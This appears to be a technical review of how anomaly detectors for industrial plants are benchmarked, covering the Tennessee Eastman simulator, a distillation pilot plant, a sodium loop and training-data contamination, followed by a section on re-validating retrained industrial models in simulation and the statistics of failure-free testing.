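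The benchmarks below test detectors that look for anomalies in a plant, not tools that monitor AI models. They still matter to most operators because anomaly detection is part of virtually all industrial control systems, according to *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025).

### How a benchmark works

Researchers start with recordings of a process, labelled to show when it was normal and when it wasn't. They usually train the detector on normal data alone, because plants have a lot of it and few recorded faults. The trained detector gives every new sample an anomaly score, and any score above a threshold counts as an alarm. The researchers then compare the alarms with the labels.

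Two basic measures are precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, which is another name for the detection rate. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 describes a detector at a single threshold. Two other common measures cover all thresholds. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises from 0 to 1. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so a detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

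A control room uses only one threshold, which must keep false alarms within the alarm budget. The detection rate at that budget is therefore the most useful figure for an operator, but many benchmarks don't report it.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

The Tennessee Eastman process is the most widely used benchmark for chemical plants. Downs and Vogel published this simulation in 1993 and based it on an existing plant. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists its five main units as a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. Four gases react to form two liquid products and a by-product.

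*Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 neural-network detectors on this simulator, then the largest test of its kind. The version used records 53 variables every three minutes and contains 20 types of fault, with 500 runs of each. Each test run lasts 48 hours.

All 27 detectors scored highly, with F1 scores from 0.91 to 0.97, but an untrained network included as a baseline came 11th. A likely explanation is that a network with random weights produces much the same output whatever it receives, so its error is large whenever a reading is far from average. This makes it a crude check for readings far from average, and the simulated faults were obvious enough for it to find.

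The simulator has other weaknesses. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, point out that its faults are sudden steps that last for the rest of the run, and that the standard data covers only one operating point. Real plants change products and load. Newer simulations partly fix this. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) uses a set with 28 faults and several operating modes, and warns that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another. For example, the plant makes equal masses of its two products in one mode and a 90/10 mix in another, so a detector trained only in the first may flag flows and temperatures that are normal in the second.

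### How scoring can flatter a detector

Consider a detector that raises an alarm on every sample. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of samples that are abnormal, a. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

If 10% of samples are abnormal, this useless detector gets 0.18. If 87.5% are abnormal, it gets 0.9333.

In the 2023 comparison, eight of the 27 detectors, including the untrained one, had an F1 of 0.9333, and four more were between 0.9334 and 0.9337. Eight different designs are unlikely to tie by chance. They may have been raising an alarm almost all the time, but this is a guess, because Hartung and colleagues don't give the share of abnormal samples.

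They also tuned each detector's settings on part of the test data, including faults, and scored it on most of the rest. A plant can't tune a detector on a fault it has never had, so its detector would probably be less well tuned.

Another common practice, called point adjustment, gives a detector credit for an entire fault if it flags any sample within it. The idea is reasonable, since one alarm may be enough to alert an operator, but it rewards guessing. Suppose a recording has 20,000 samples and ten faults of 200 samples each, and a detector flags 1% of samples at random. The chance that it hits a given fault at least once is

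1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

After point adjustment, its recall is therefore about 0.87. The detector also flags about 180 normal samples, but these are few compared with the about 1,730 abnormal samples it is credited with detecting. Its F1 is 0.89 with the adjustment and 0.02 without it.

*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares more than 20 metrics and reports that some are up to ten times better than others at distinguishing a real detector from random guessing. Point-adjusted F1 and the NAB score, a widely used metric that rewards early alarms, were among the weakest. *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) shows that specially designed predictions can easily game metrics that score whole intervals, and argues that this adds to an "illusion of progress".

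Easy test data inflates a detector's score, just as a lenient metric does. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) demonstrates this with a deliberately simple rule that counts, for each sample, the variables below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. The paper compares this rule with two recent neural methods and two established baselines on a popular collection of datasets, and uses it as an example of a simple method that can appear convincing. A new detector's high score therefore means little unless researchers also report the score of a trivial detector.

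### Thirty detectors on a real distillation plant

Companies rarely publish data from their plants. Hartung and colleagues cite a review in which only 12% of the methods had been applied to real industrial data. *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) makes testing on real data easier by providing labelled recordings from a running process at the chemical company BASF and from several laboratory and pilot plants. The researchers couldn't share every detail of the BASF process, but they fully describe the smaller plants and their faults.

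Hartung and colleagues compared 30 detectors, 26 neural and four classical, on recordings from one of the pilot plants. The plant, at the Technical University of Munich's Straubing campus, has two distillation columns, 34 sensors and actuators, and a capacity of five tonnes a year. It ran with water, a mixture of butanol and water, and a reactive mixture of chemicals called OME. The faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operator mistakes. The researchers deliberately caused some of these when they didn't occur naturally.

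The detectors' average F1 was 0.859 on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and 0.532 on the real plant. AUPRC fell from 0.906 to 0.361. No detector had an F1 above 0.718 on any of the three mixtures.

The table also shows the share of abnormal samples in the test data and the F1 that a constant alarm would get, calculated with the formula above.

| Data | Abnormal samples | F1 of a constant alarm | Average F1 | Best F1 | Average AUPRC |
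|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.40 | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.216 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.58 | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.376 |
| OME | 36% | 0.53 | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.491 |

On butanol, the average detector did worse than a constant alarm would, and the best did only slightly better. The AUPRC results are similar. A detector that guesses gets an AUPRC about equal to the share of abnormal samples, and the averages on water and butanol are slightly below that. These comparisons are rough because Hartung and colleagues used versions of F1 and AUPRC that measure how far alarms and faults overlap in time and penalise one long alarm that covers several faults. A constant alarm would probably score less than the table suggests.

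A simulated fault lasts for the rest of its run, so abnormal samples are probably far more common in the simulated data than in the real data, and that alone raises both scores. Some of the drop from 0.859 to 0.532 may come from this difference rather than from the difficulty of real data.

Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to three features of the real plant: its faults develop gradually, its sensors are 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones, and its controllers hide faults. Suppose a pipe that feeds steam to a column slowly clogs. The controller keeps the column's temperature at its setpoint by gradually opening the steam valve further. A detector that receives only temperatures would miss the fault until the valve was fully open. Hartung and colleagues therefore recommend giving detectors the valve positions and other control actions as well as the measurements. They also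 expect some delay in detection, because faults in distillation take 10 to 60 minutes to develop.

No detector was best on every dataset. *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the individual results. LSTM-2S2-P, a neural network that predicts the next readings, came first by F1 on water and on butanol, but 28th of 30 on both OME and the simulator. An engineer choosing by simulator score would have rejected it. Rankings also depended on the metric. On OME, GenAD had the highest AUPRC but the second-lowest F1. It probably ranked the samples well but had a badly placed threshold, which engineers could correct more easily than a poor ranking.

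The researchers have given conflicting accounts of whether neural networks outperform simpler methods. In June 2026, they wrote that neural detectors consistently outperformed classical ones. But the February abstract of *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* says that simple techniques often matched or outperformed more complex models.

The results fit the February version better. The June claim compares the best of 26 neural detectors with the best of four classical ones on each mixture, and the best of 26 would tend to score higher even if the two groups were equally good. The best single neural detector averaged an F1 of 0.590 over the three mixtures, and the best classical one averaged 0.562. The four classical detectors had the highest average AUPRC of any group, and one of them tied for first among all 30 detectors.

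### The same disturbances on a simulator and a sodium loop

The distillation study compared faults at one plant with different faults on the simulator, so either the plants or the faults could have caused the difference. Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory, applied the same kinds of disturbance to a simulated and a real process. The simulator was again Tennessee Eastman, with 53 channels of data. The real process was a research facility's test loop that circulates hot liquid sodium, with 143 channels.

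Blakely took recordings of normal operation, altered some of the values to imitate an attack, and checked whether detectors trained on the unaltered recordings flagged the altered ones. Nine kinds of disturbance came from an analysis of how the sodium loop's controls could fail. Two need equipment that the simulator lacks, so seven ran on both the simulator and the real loop.

The size of each disturbance depends on the channel. If a channel's permitted range starts at ℓ and has width S, the altered value is

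x = ℓ + S × b

where b is a random number between 0 and 1. There are four tiers of severity. In the mildest, b varies as much as the channel does in normal operation. In the second, which supplies the main results, b has a standard deviation of one sixth around the channel's usual average. On one simulator channel that Blakely describes, this is about three times the normal variation. The third tier favours values near the limits, and the fourth can go beyond them.

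The second tier matters most because an ordinary limit alarm doesn't help there. The one Blakely tested caught nothing in that tier, though it never raised a false alarm.

The 11 detectors fall into four families. The classical family includes principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few combinations of channels that account for most of the variation in normal data. It then rebuilds each new sample from those combinations. If flow and pressure normally rise together and a sample has high flow and low pressure, the rebuilt sample will differ from the real one, and the size of the difference is the anomaly score. The neural family consists of an autoencoder, which also compresses and rebuilds each sample but can learn curved relations, and a network that forecasts the next readings. The other two families learn which channels depend on each other and detect when those relations break.

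The table shows the best detection rate among classical detectors and among neural detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a detector that scores every sample raises about three false alarms a day.

| Disturbance | Sodium loop, classical | Sodium loop, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors moved together | 1.00 | 0.12 | Not possible | Not possible |
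| Sensors pinned to a fixed value | 1.00 | 0.10 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Artificial oscillation in flow readings | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Related readings shifted together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Growing noise in a sensor | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
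| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gap in performance between the simulator and the real process varied widely by detector and type of anomaly. The best neural detector found all the sensor-drift samples on the simulator but only a tenth of them on the real sodium loop. The best classical detector did almost as well on the loop as on the simulator, except on flow oscillation, where its score fell from 1.00 to 0.06.

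These rates are per sample, not per attack, so an operator could notice an attack even when the rate is low. At one sample every 30 seconds, an hour-long attack spans 120 samples. A detector that flags 10% of them would raise about 12 alarms in that hour, compared with about one false alarm every eight hours in normal operation. An alert operator might well react to that. At a rate of 1%, the detector would raise about one alarm, which is much easier to dismiss.

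Blakely also checked whether the detectors ranked in the same order on both processes. At the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs switched order. The rankings tended to agree, but the evidence for this is weak. The probability of so much agreement by chance was about 2% in the main analysis and about 15% under two other reasonable ways of averaging. A plant could use a simulator to shortlist detectors, but it shouldn't expect the same detection rates on its own equipment.

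The ranking of detectors changed more between kinds of disturbance within one process than between the two processes. An operator mainly worried about sensor drift should therefore look first at benchmarks that test it, even on a different kind of plant, and then at benchmarks of similar plants with other faults.

### Why detectors miss different things

A detector's performance depends heavily on what it measures. The rate-of-change detector described earlier, one of the classical detectors, misses constant offsets and frozen sensors, but its AUC was 1.000 on four other disturbances.

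Detectors that learn relations between channels can miss a different kind of attack, in which the attacker moves several readings together in a way that respects the physics, so the relations still hold. On the sodium loop, the best detector in this dependency family flagged only 2% of such samples but all the samples with growing noise, which weakens the relations. The intact relations don't fully explain the misses, because the same family caught all the physically consistent shifts on the simulator.

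Replayed readings evaded all the detectors because they were copies of normal data. The attacker records an hour of normal operation and plays it back, so the values and the relations between the replayed channels are all real. A detector that compares samples with normal operation therefore finds no anomaly. Engineers could search the historian for exact repeats, since noise makes it practically impossible for a long series of real readings to occur twice, but an attacker could evade this search by adding a little noise. Engineers could check more reliably by comparing the readings with an independent signal, or by making a small change to the process and confirming that the readings respond.

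Covering these gaps requires several detectors of different types, but their false alarms add up. Four detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, could together produce a rate of up to 0.4%, or about 12 false alarms a day. To keep the total at three a day, the plant would have to set a stricter threshold for each detector, which lowers its detection rate.

For the same reason, the figures in the table's classical column are somewhat too favorable. Each is the best result from four classical detectors on that disturbance, and an operator can't know in advance which detector will do best. The neural family had only two detectors to choose from.

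The sodium loop also shows how AUC can mislead. The autoencoder's AUC on the pinned sensors was 0.965, but at the alarm budget neither neural detector flagged more than 10% of the samples in the second tier. AUC can be high when abnormal samples usually score above normal ones, even if a few normal samples score higher still. When the budget is one false positive in a thousand, those few normal samples determine the threshold.

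### How far to trust the sodium-loop figures

Blakely's study is a preprint, so other researchers may not have reviewed it yet. Its most important limitation for a working plant is that the test windows came from the same period as the training data. Blakely compared altered readings with the original readings for that period, which the detectors had already learned. This is a fair test of whether a disturbance stands out from normal operation, but it doesn't measure how the detectors would perform six months later.

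The thresholds came from the training data too. A detector usually fits its training data more closely than new data, so a threshold that gives three false alarms a day on the training recordings may give more on new ones, though Blakely didn't measure how many.

The simulated attacker never adapted to the detector. An attacker who could test attacks against the installed detector might find a disturbance that damages the plant but stays under the threshold, so the detection rates of 1.00 don't apply to such an attacker.

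Blakely added the disturbances to the recordings afterwards, so the controllers didn't respond to them. In the distillation plant, the controllers' response was part of what made faults hard to detect. The missing response may be one reason the best classical detectors were nearly perfect on the sodium loop while no detector did well on the distillation column. However, a response can also help detection, because a detector might pick up unusually strong control action. Blakely leaves open whether the missing response made detection easier or harder.

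Finally, both processes ran almost entirely at a steady state. On the sodium loop, 96.4% of the labelled segments were steady, and none was a startup or shutdown. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better than classical ones in plants whose operating conditions change often, where no single description of normal operation fits. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (Krasnikov, 2026) supports this with data from real equipment whose behaviour is irregular and changes on several time scales. On that data, autoencoders consistently did better than isolation forest, a classical method that Blakely also tested.

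Engineers at a plant that runs steadily for months therefore have good reason to try PCA or a similar method first, especially as retraining is quick and takes little compute. They have less reason to if the plant starts and stops daily. In either case, they can test the candidate methods on their own recordings before they decide.

### Training on contaminated data

Most benchmarks assume that the data labelled normal is normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it isn't in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They used recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed where researchers carried out real attacks, and trained 11 detectors on partly contaminated normal data.

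They contaminated the training data in three ways. The first added randomly chosen attack samples as if they were normal, which could happen by accident if an attack went unnoticed. The second added the attack samples closest to the average normal sample. The third added random noise to some of the normal samples. The contamination was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean training data.

The table shows seven of the detectors. The loss is the largest drop in F1 under any type and amount of contamination.

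| Detector | F1, clean training data | Attack samples missed | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (neural, uses sequences) | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Autoencoder (neural, single samples) | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
| One-class SVM | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |

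Even 1% of random attack samples severely degraded detection. The F1 score of the nearest-neighbours detector fell from 0.85 to 0.34, and that of the LSTM autoencoder fell from 0.88 to 0.44. The detectors that did best on clean data often lost the most.

The nearest-neighbours detector scores a sample by its distance from the fifth-closest sample in the training data. If the training data contains a few samples of an attack, the next sample of the same attack has close neighbours and looks normal. PCA summarises all the training data in a few directions, which barely shift when 1% of the samples are odd. Isolation forest did no worse with contaminated training data, but it detected less to begin with, missing 42% of the attack samples even when trained on clean data.

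Ozbek and colleagues' data split probably exaggerates these losses. For most detectors, they assigned samples to training and testing at random, so of two readings taken moments apart, one could be used for training and the other for testing. The contaminated training data therefore contained near-copies of the test attacks. A future attack of the same type would differ somewhat more from the training data, so the detector might still notice it. The random split also tends to raise the clean scores. They kept the LSTM autoencoder's data in time order, but took the attack samples in its contaminated training data from the random split.

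In another respect, the test was too easy. After each round of training, Ozbek and colleagues set the threshold using clean, labelled data that included attacks. Few plants have such data, and one without it might set the threshold at the top 0.1% of scores in its training data, to match its alarm budget. Suppose 1% of that training data comes from an unnoticed attack, and the detector scores every attack sample higher than every normal one. The top 0.1% then consists entirely of attack samples, and about 90% of the attack samples fall below the threshold. The detector would miss about 90% of the samples in the next attack of the same kind. This would affect PCA as much as any other method, so PCA's stability in the benchmark depends partly on the clean data used to set the threshold.

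Ozbek and colleagues found that random noise in the training data did little harm, but they tested only small, unbiased noise. A sensor that reads 3 mm/s too high for a month adds a consistent error to the training data, which could do much more harm.

These results matter for routine retraining because CISA advises operators to keep updating their models with new plant data. If a plant retrains its detector each month on the last 30 days of data, 1% of that data is about seven hours. One undetected fault during a night shift could therefore be enough to make some detectors classify the fault as normal. With two years of data, 1% is about a week, so a longer training period dilutes a single fault but also keeps more outdated data.

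Contamination may also have affected the distillation benchmark. Abnormal samples made up 20% of the training data for water, 24% for butanol and 4% for OME. The detectors did best on OME, both in absolute terms and relative to a detector that always raises an alarm. With only three mixtures, this could easily be a coincidence, and any effect would depend on whether the detectors treated the abnormal samples as normal during training.

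A plant can reduce the risk by removing the hours around known faults, repairs and security incidents from the training data before it retrains. Somebody should review the periods that the current detector flagged, because removing them all automatically might prevent the new version from learning about a legitimate change. For example, if the crew fits a new type of bearing and the current detector flags all its readings, automatic removal would delete the data that the new version needs. The plant should also keep a fixed set of recorded faults, never use it for training, and reject any new version that detects fewer of them than the current one does.

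### From plant detectors to model monitors

Some of these findings carry over to a monitor that watches an industrial model. If the monitor applies PCA or a similar method to the model's inputs, it misses the same things as a plant detector, including replayed readings. It also needs a threshold that suits its alarm budget, and it can learn to treat contaminated data as normal. If a monitor's only good results come from a simulator, an operator should be as cautious about it as about a plant detector with the same record.

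A detection rate for unusual data doesn't carry over to detecting wrong forecasts. Suppose that over a few years the data from a generator is unusual ten times. Six of these are real faults that the forecasting model predicts correctly, two are harmless changes such as a hot summer, and two are caused by a drifting sensor that makes the forecasts wrong. Another time, a new bearing makes the forecasts wrong but leaves the readings unchanged. A detector that flagged all ten cases of unusual data would catch only two of the three cases of wrong forecasts.

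A detector that flags all ten unusual occasions detects every generator fault. If it were used to monitor the forecasting model, only two of its ten alarms would be correct, and it would miss one of the three occasions when the model was wrong.

An attack on a process may last minutes, and most of these benchmarks score each sample or short window separately. A model, however, may become outdated over months, so the important measure for a monitor is how long the model gives bad results before an alarm. Blakely's test couldn't have measured this because its test data came from the training period.

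A benchmark for monitors therefore needs labels that record when the model's predictions became worse, not just when the plant behaved unusually. Cerqueira and colleagues' framework is for benchmarking drift detectors in general, so an operator would still want results from plant data.

Researchers could create such a test from existing recordings. They could train a soft sensor on part of the distillation data to estimate a flow rate from temperatures and pressures. The real flow meter, hidden from the soft sensor, would supply the ground truth at every moment. They could then run several monitors on the soft sensor's inputs and outputs and count how often an alarm came before the soft sensor's error exceeded a chosen limit, and how often one came while the estimates were still good. A short recording would mostly test sudden changes, so testing for the gradual ageing of a model would require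 data from a plant that had run for years.

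## Re-validation in simulation: the procedure and the experiments

When monitoring shows that a model is out of date, engineers usually retrain it, but the new version may be worse than the old one. Re-validation should reveal this before the plant relies on the new version. Much of it takes place in simulation, because testing a failure prediction on real equipment could mean destroying a generator. The procedure is mostly careful record-keeping. Knowing whether a model that passes in a simulator will also work in the plant is much harder, and few researchers have measured how much its performance differs between the two.

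### From trigger to release

Suppose a utility uses version 3.2 of its model to forecast bearing failures in its 50 similar generators. Crews have fitted a new type of bearing in some machines, so the engineers retrain the model on more recent data and get version 3.3, the candidate. All numbers for this fleet are illustrative.

A retrained model always needs re-validation. An unchanged model needs it too if the plant or the data has changed, for example after a technician installs a different kind of vibration sensor. A drift warning is another reason to repeat the tests. They also need repeating at regular intervals, because a slow change may never set off an alarm.

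The engineers first freeze version 3.3 by storing its parameters, the warning threshold, a list of the training data, and the code that prepares the readings. That code is easy to forget, but if someone later changes how it fills gaps in the data, the same parameters can give different forecasts. The test results would then no longer apply to the model the utility uses.

Next, the engineers replay logged data in time order. Version 3.3 was trained on records that end a year ago, and they test it on the 12 months since. If they had split the records at random, the model might have been trained on Tuesday's readings from a failing bearing and tested on Monday's. The replay should also give the model only the data that was available at the time. If a clerk entered a repair three days late, the repair should appear three days late in the replay.

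When the engineers hold back a year of data, the candidate can't learn from the period most like the present. They could retrain it on everything once it passes, but that would produce a new version that nobody has tested.

Replaying logged plant data suits a model that only gives advice. It is much less useful for testing a controller, because the log records only how the plant responded to the old controller's settings. If the new controller would have opened a valve further, the log can't show what would have happened next, so engineers need a simulator.

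The generator model needs a simulator because real failures are rare. The engineers simulate bearings that wear out at different speeds, sensors that drift or freeze, and events such as a sudden loss of load at full power. They then run a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which a real transmitter and network gateway pass simulated vibration to the model. This test can expose wrong units and late readings that a software-only test would miss.

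Even the same code can behave differently on different computers. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a competition on a simulated power grid, a controller that uses optimisation and short simulations instead of a learned model. On their own computers, it recalculated how power would redistribute whenever the grid's layout changed. On the competition's platform, it kept using figures for the initial layout. The controller made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, but the slowest took 10.2 seconds. That delay didn't matter because decisions were five minutes apart, but it would in a control loop that acts every second.

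If the candidate passes these tests, it goes into shadow mode, where the engineers log its forecasts but hide them from the maintenance crews. A month of 30-day forecasts takes 60 days to score in full. The engineers can learn something sooner by sending someone to inspect the bearings on which the two versions disagree.

The utility then releases the candidate on five generators, while version 3.2 keeps running in the background for comparison. Before the release, the engineers write down what would trigger a rollback, or return to version 3.2, such as the candidate missing a single failure that version 3.2 predicted. They also rehearse the switch. A rollback helps only if the old version still suits the plant. On generators with the new bearings, version 3.2 may be the worse choice, and the crews would do better to use the fallback, the ordinary maintenance schedule.

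### A better average and a failed test

The engineers write the pass rule before they see any results. Each case in the replay is a 30-day forecast for one generator, with one forecast per generator per month so that they don't overlap. An error is either a false warning or a missed failure. If a crew replaced a bearing after a warning, the engineers use the wear on the old part to judge whether the warning was right.

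| Test | Rule | Version 3.2 | Version 3.3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 replayed cases | No more errors than version 3.2 | 60 errors | 46 errors | Pass |
| Steady running, 480 cases | At most two more errors than version 3.2 | 48 | 29 | Pass |
| Changing load, 80 cases | At most two more errors than version 3.2 | 8 | 5 | Pass |
| Frequent starts, 40 cases | At most two more errors than version 3.2 | 4 | 12 | Fail |
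| 300 simulated bearing failures | A warning before every failure | 300 warnings | 300 warnings | Pass |

Version 3.3 cuts the overall error rate from 10% to 7.7%, but triples the error rate for generators that start often. When a generator starts, its shaft passes through speeds at which it resonates, and vibration briefly rises. The new training data contained few starts, so version 3.3 misclassifies this vibration as wear. The overall error rate does not reveal the problem because steady running makes up 80% of the cases.

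Forty cases is a small sample, so the engineers check whether chance could explain the result. Only version 3.3 was wrong in nine of the cases with frequent starts, and only version 3.2 was wrong in one. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

They add older records with many starts to the training data to produce version 3.4, then repeat all the tests. If they keep trying new versions on the same 600 cases, one may eventually pass by luck, so they should save some cases for a final test. Krame Kadurha and colleagues compared 14 versions of their controller on the same 208 scenarios. On a final set of 208 new scenarios, the chosen version's score fell from 72.9 to 64.4, although it completed slightly more of them. The researchers haven't found the cause. Part of the drop may come from choosing the best of many versions, which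 tends to inflate its score on the scenarios used for the choice.

The same controller contains a small re-validation procedure of its own. One of its settings is a choice of three power lines to keep switched off, and a rule decides whether to replace that choice with an alternative. Both run on the same N scenarios. If the average gain in score is Δ and the gains have standard deviation s, the alternative replaces the incumbent only if

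Δ > 1.96 × s / √N

If the result is inconclusive, the incumbent stays. The competition left time to test only ten scenarios. On these, the alternative scored 16.5 points higher than the incumbent, on a scale from −100 to 100, which was enough for acceptance under the rule. But the controller's score on the 208 validation scenarios rose by only 0.78 points, which could easily be chance. In the final phase, the alternative scored 4.2 points lower than the incumbent in the same kind of test, so the incumbent stayed.

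The factor of 1.96 is slightly too lenient for ten scenarios. If the gains are normally distributed, an alternative that is no better would pass about 4% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. Ten scenarios also can't represent the variety of conditions on a grid, which is the larger problem.

### What a clean test proves

Versions 3.2 and 3.3 both warned of all 300 simulated bearing failures. If a model misses each failure independently with probability p, the chance that it misses none in n trials is

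(1 − p)ⁿ

If n trials produce no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate p is the value of p that would give a 5% chance of that result. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With no misses in 300 trials, the engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 470 trials to make the same claim.

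The rule also applies to hours of operation. A waterworks that wants to show that its chlorine model causes a dangerous dose less than once in 10,000 hours needs about 30,000 failure-free hours, or 3.4 years. A month in shadow mode without failures is 720 hours, which supports only a claim of less than one failure every 240 hours, or ten days.

An annex to the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 uses the same arithmetic for existing software, according to Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The annex is informative, not mandatory. It gives these figures for 95% confidence:

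| Safety grade | Failure-free demands, for functions that rarely act | Failure-free hours, for functions in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 300 | 3 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| 3 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 4 (highest) | 300,000 | 3 billion |

Each grade covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and the figures are for the strict end of that range, so grade 2 needs 30 million hours here. Showing fewer than one failure per million hours, the lenient end of grade 2, would take only 3 million.

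Research tests are often much smaller. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) used 10,000 simulated outages to train a model that restores power, and 100 others to test it. Even if the model had no failures in those 100 tests, the result would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 3%.

The test may also contain fewer independent trials than simulated failures. Suppose the 300 bearing failures are 30 slight variations on each of ten basic faults. If the model either catches all the variations of a fault or misses them all, the engineers have only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a method for calculating cautious bounds when assessors doubt that their tests are independent.

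The bound also holds only if operating conditions are as common in service as in the simulation. Suppose 15 of the 300 simulated failures (5%) happen on generators that start often. Detecting all 15 supports only a miss rate below 18% for such generators. If the utility later switches to daily starts, and half of all failures then happen under these conditions, the misses among them could alone bring the overall miss rate to 9%, despite the earlier claim of less than 1%. The engineers could instead run 300 trials for each operating condition, but this wouldn't help with a condition that the simulator can't produce.

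Daniels and Tudor go further and reject failure-rate statistics for software. They argue that software doesn't wear out at random, and that its chance of failing changes with its internal state and surroundings. In one of their examples, a program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016 and by 28 February 2020 has run for 35,040 hours without a failure. The rule of three would support a claim of less than one failure in about 11,700 hours, yet the program fails the next day.

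This is a good argument against treating hours as interchangeable. A waterworks could run 50 copies of its chlorine model in a simulator for 25 days and collect 30,000 hours, but if every copy ran with summer water, those hours would provide no evidence about winter. The argument is weaker against trials that sample the relevant conditions at random. A frozen neural network without memory gives the same output for the same input, so the uncertainty is about which inputs it will receive, and sampling can measure that. The software around the network can still contain faults, such as a leap-year fault, that engineers should look for in other ways.

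### Whether an update restarts the count

Daniels and Tudor say that any change to software, including a repair, restarts the experiment unless engineers can justify keeping the earlier data. If a program fails ten times in 10,000 hours and engineers fix all ten faults, the program has no known faults, but nobody has shown that it can run for 10,000 hours without a failure.

It seems wasteful to discard years of good service because of a small update. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much of the old record can count towards the new version. Suppose the old version fails on a known share p of the occasions when it has to act, and the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse is c. The expected failure rate of the new version is then at most

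1 − (1 − p) × c

If the old failure rate is 0.1% and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the bound is 0.1%. The assessor can't claim an improvement, because "no worse" includes "the same". If the assessor is 99% confident, the bound is 1.1%, and at 90% it is 10.1%. A small doubt raises the bound this much because the formula assumes that a new version, if worse, fails every time.

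Tests can rule out that extreme quickly. By another formula in the same article, 300 clean tests of the new version would reduce the 1.1% to about 0.10%. An assessor with a good record for the old version and some tests of the new one can therefore claim more than either would support alone. But the old record has to come from the same operating conditions, and the assessor has to justify the 99%. Version 3.3 exists because the bearings changed, so years of success with the old bearings are weak evidence of how it will perform with the new ones.

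Littlewood and colleagues also warn against assuming that the new version is as likely to be good or bad as the old one was. This can be too optimistic even when the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old version is equally likely to fail 0.1% or 10% of the time, and the update would reduce the 10% to 1% and leave the 0.1% unchanged. Fifty clean tests would almost rule out a rate of 10%, so an assessor who used the old odds would expect a failure rate of about 0.15%. But a version that fails 1% of the time often passes 50 tests. An assessor who correctly started with equal odds of 0.1% and 1% would expect a rate of about 0.45%, three times as high.

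### A laboratory column and its simulated twin

All these calculations assume that the simulator's results are correct. To check a simulator, engineers need real and simulated recordings of the same events, but such paired recordings are rare for chemical processes. Werner, Arweiler and colleagues produced a large set of them in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026).

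The real plant is a glass distillation column with a two-litre heated vessel. Researchers ran it 119 times with various mixtures and deliberate faults. Werner and colleagues adjusted their simulator by hand to match one of these runs, mainly by multiplying the heat stored in the column's glass and steel by 2.5. They then kept the plant's properties fixed and simulated 115 of the 119 runs, leaving out four in which the liquid separated into two layers, which the simulator can't represent.

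Werner and colleagues compared five runs in detail. The simulator reproduced the general course of each one, but in the run used for calibration, the simulated process moved faster than the real one. When they changed the share of liquid returned to the column, the simulated flows responded in the right direction but too weakly. The match was best for a change in heating and worst for a change in pressure, mainly because they hadn't modelled the pressure controller.

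They judge the agreement from graphs and give no overall figure for the error, but the recordings are public, so anyone could calculate one. The simulations also used some measurements from the runs they were meant to predict, including the pressure drop and the average share of liquid returned. An engineer testing a candidate under future conditions wouldn't have those measurements.

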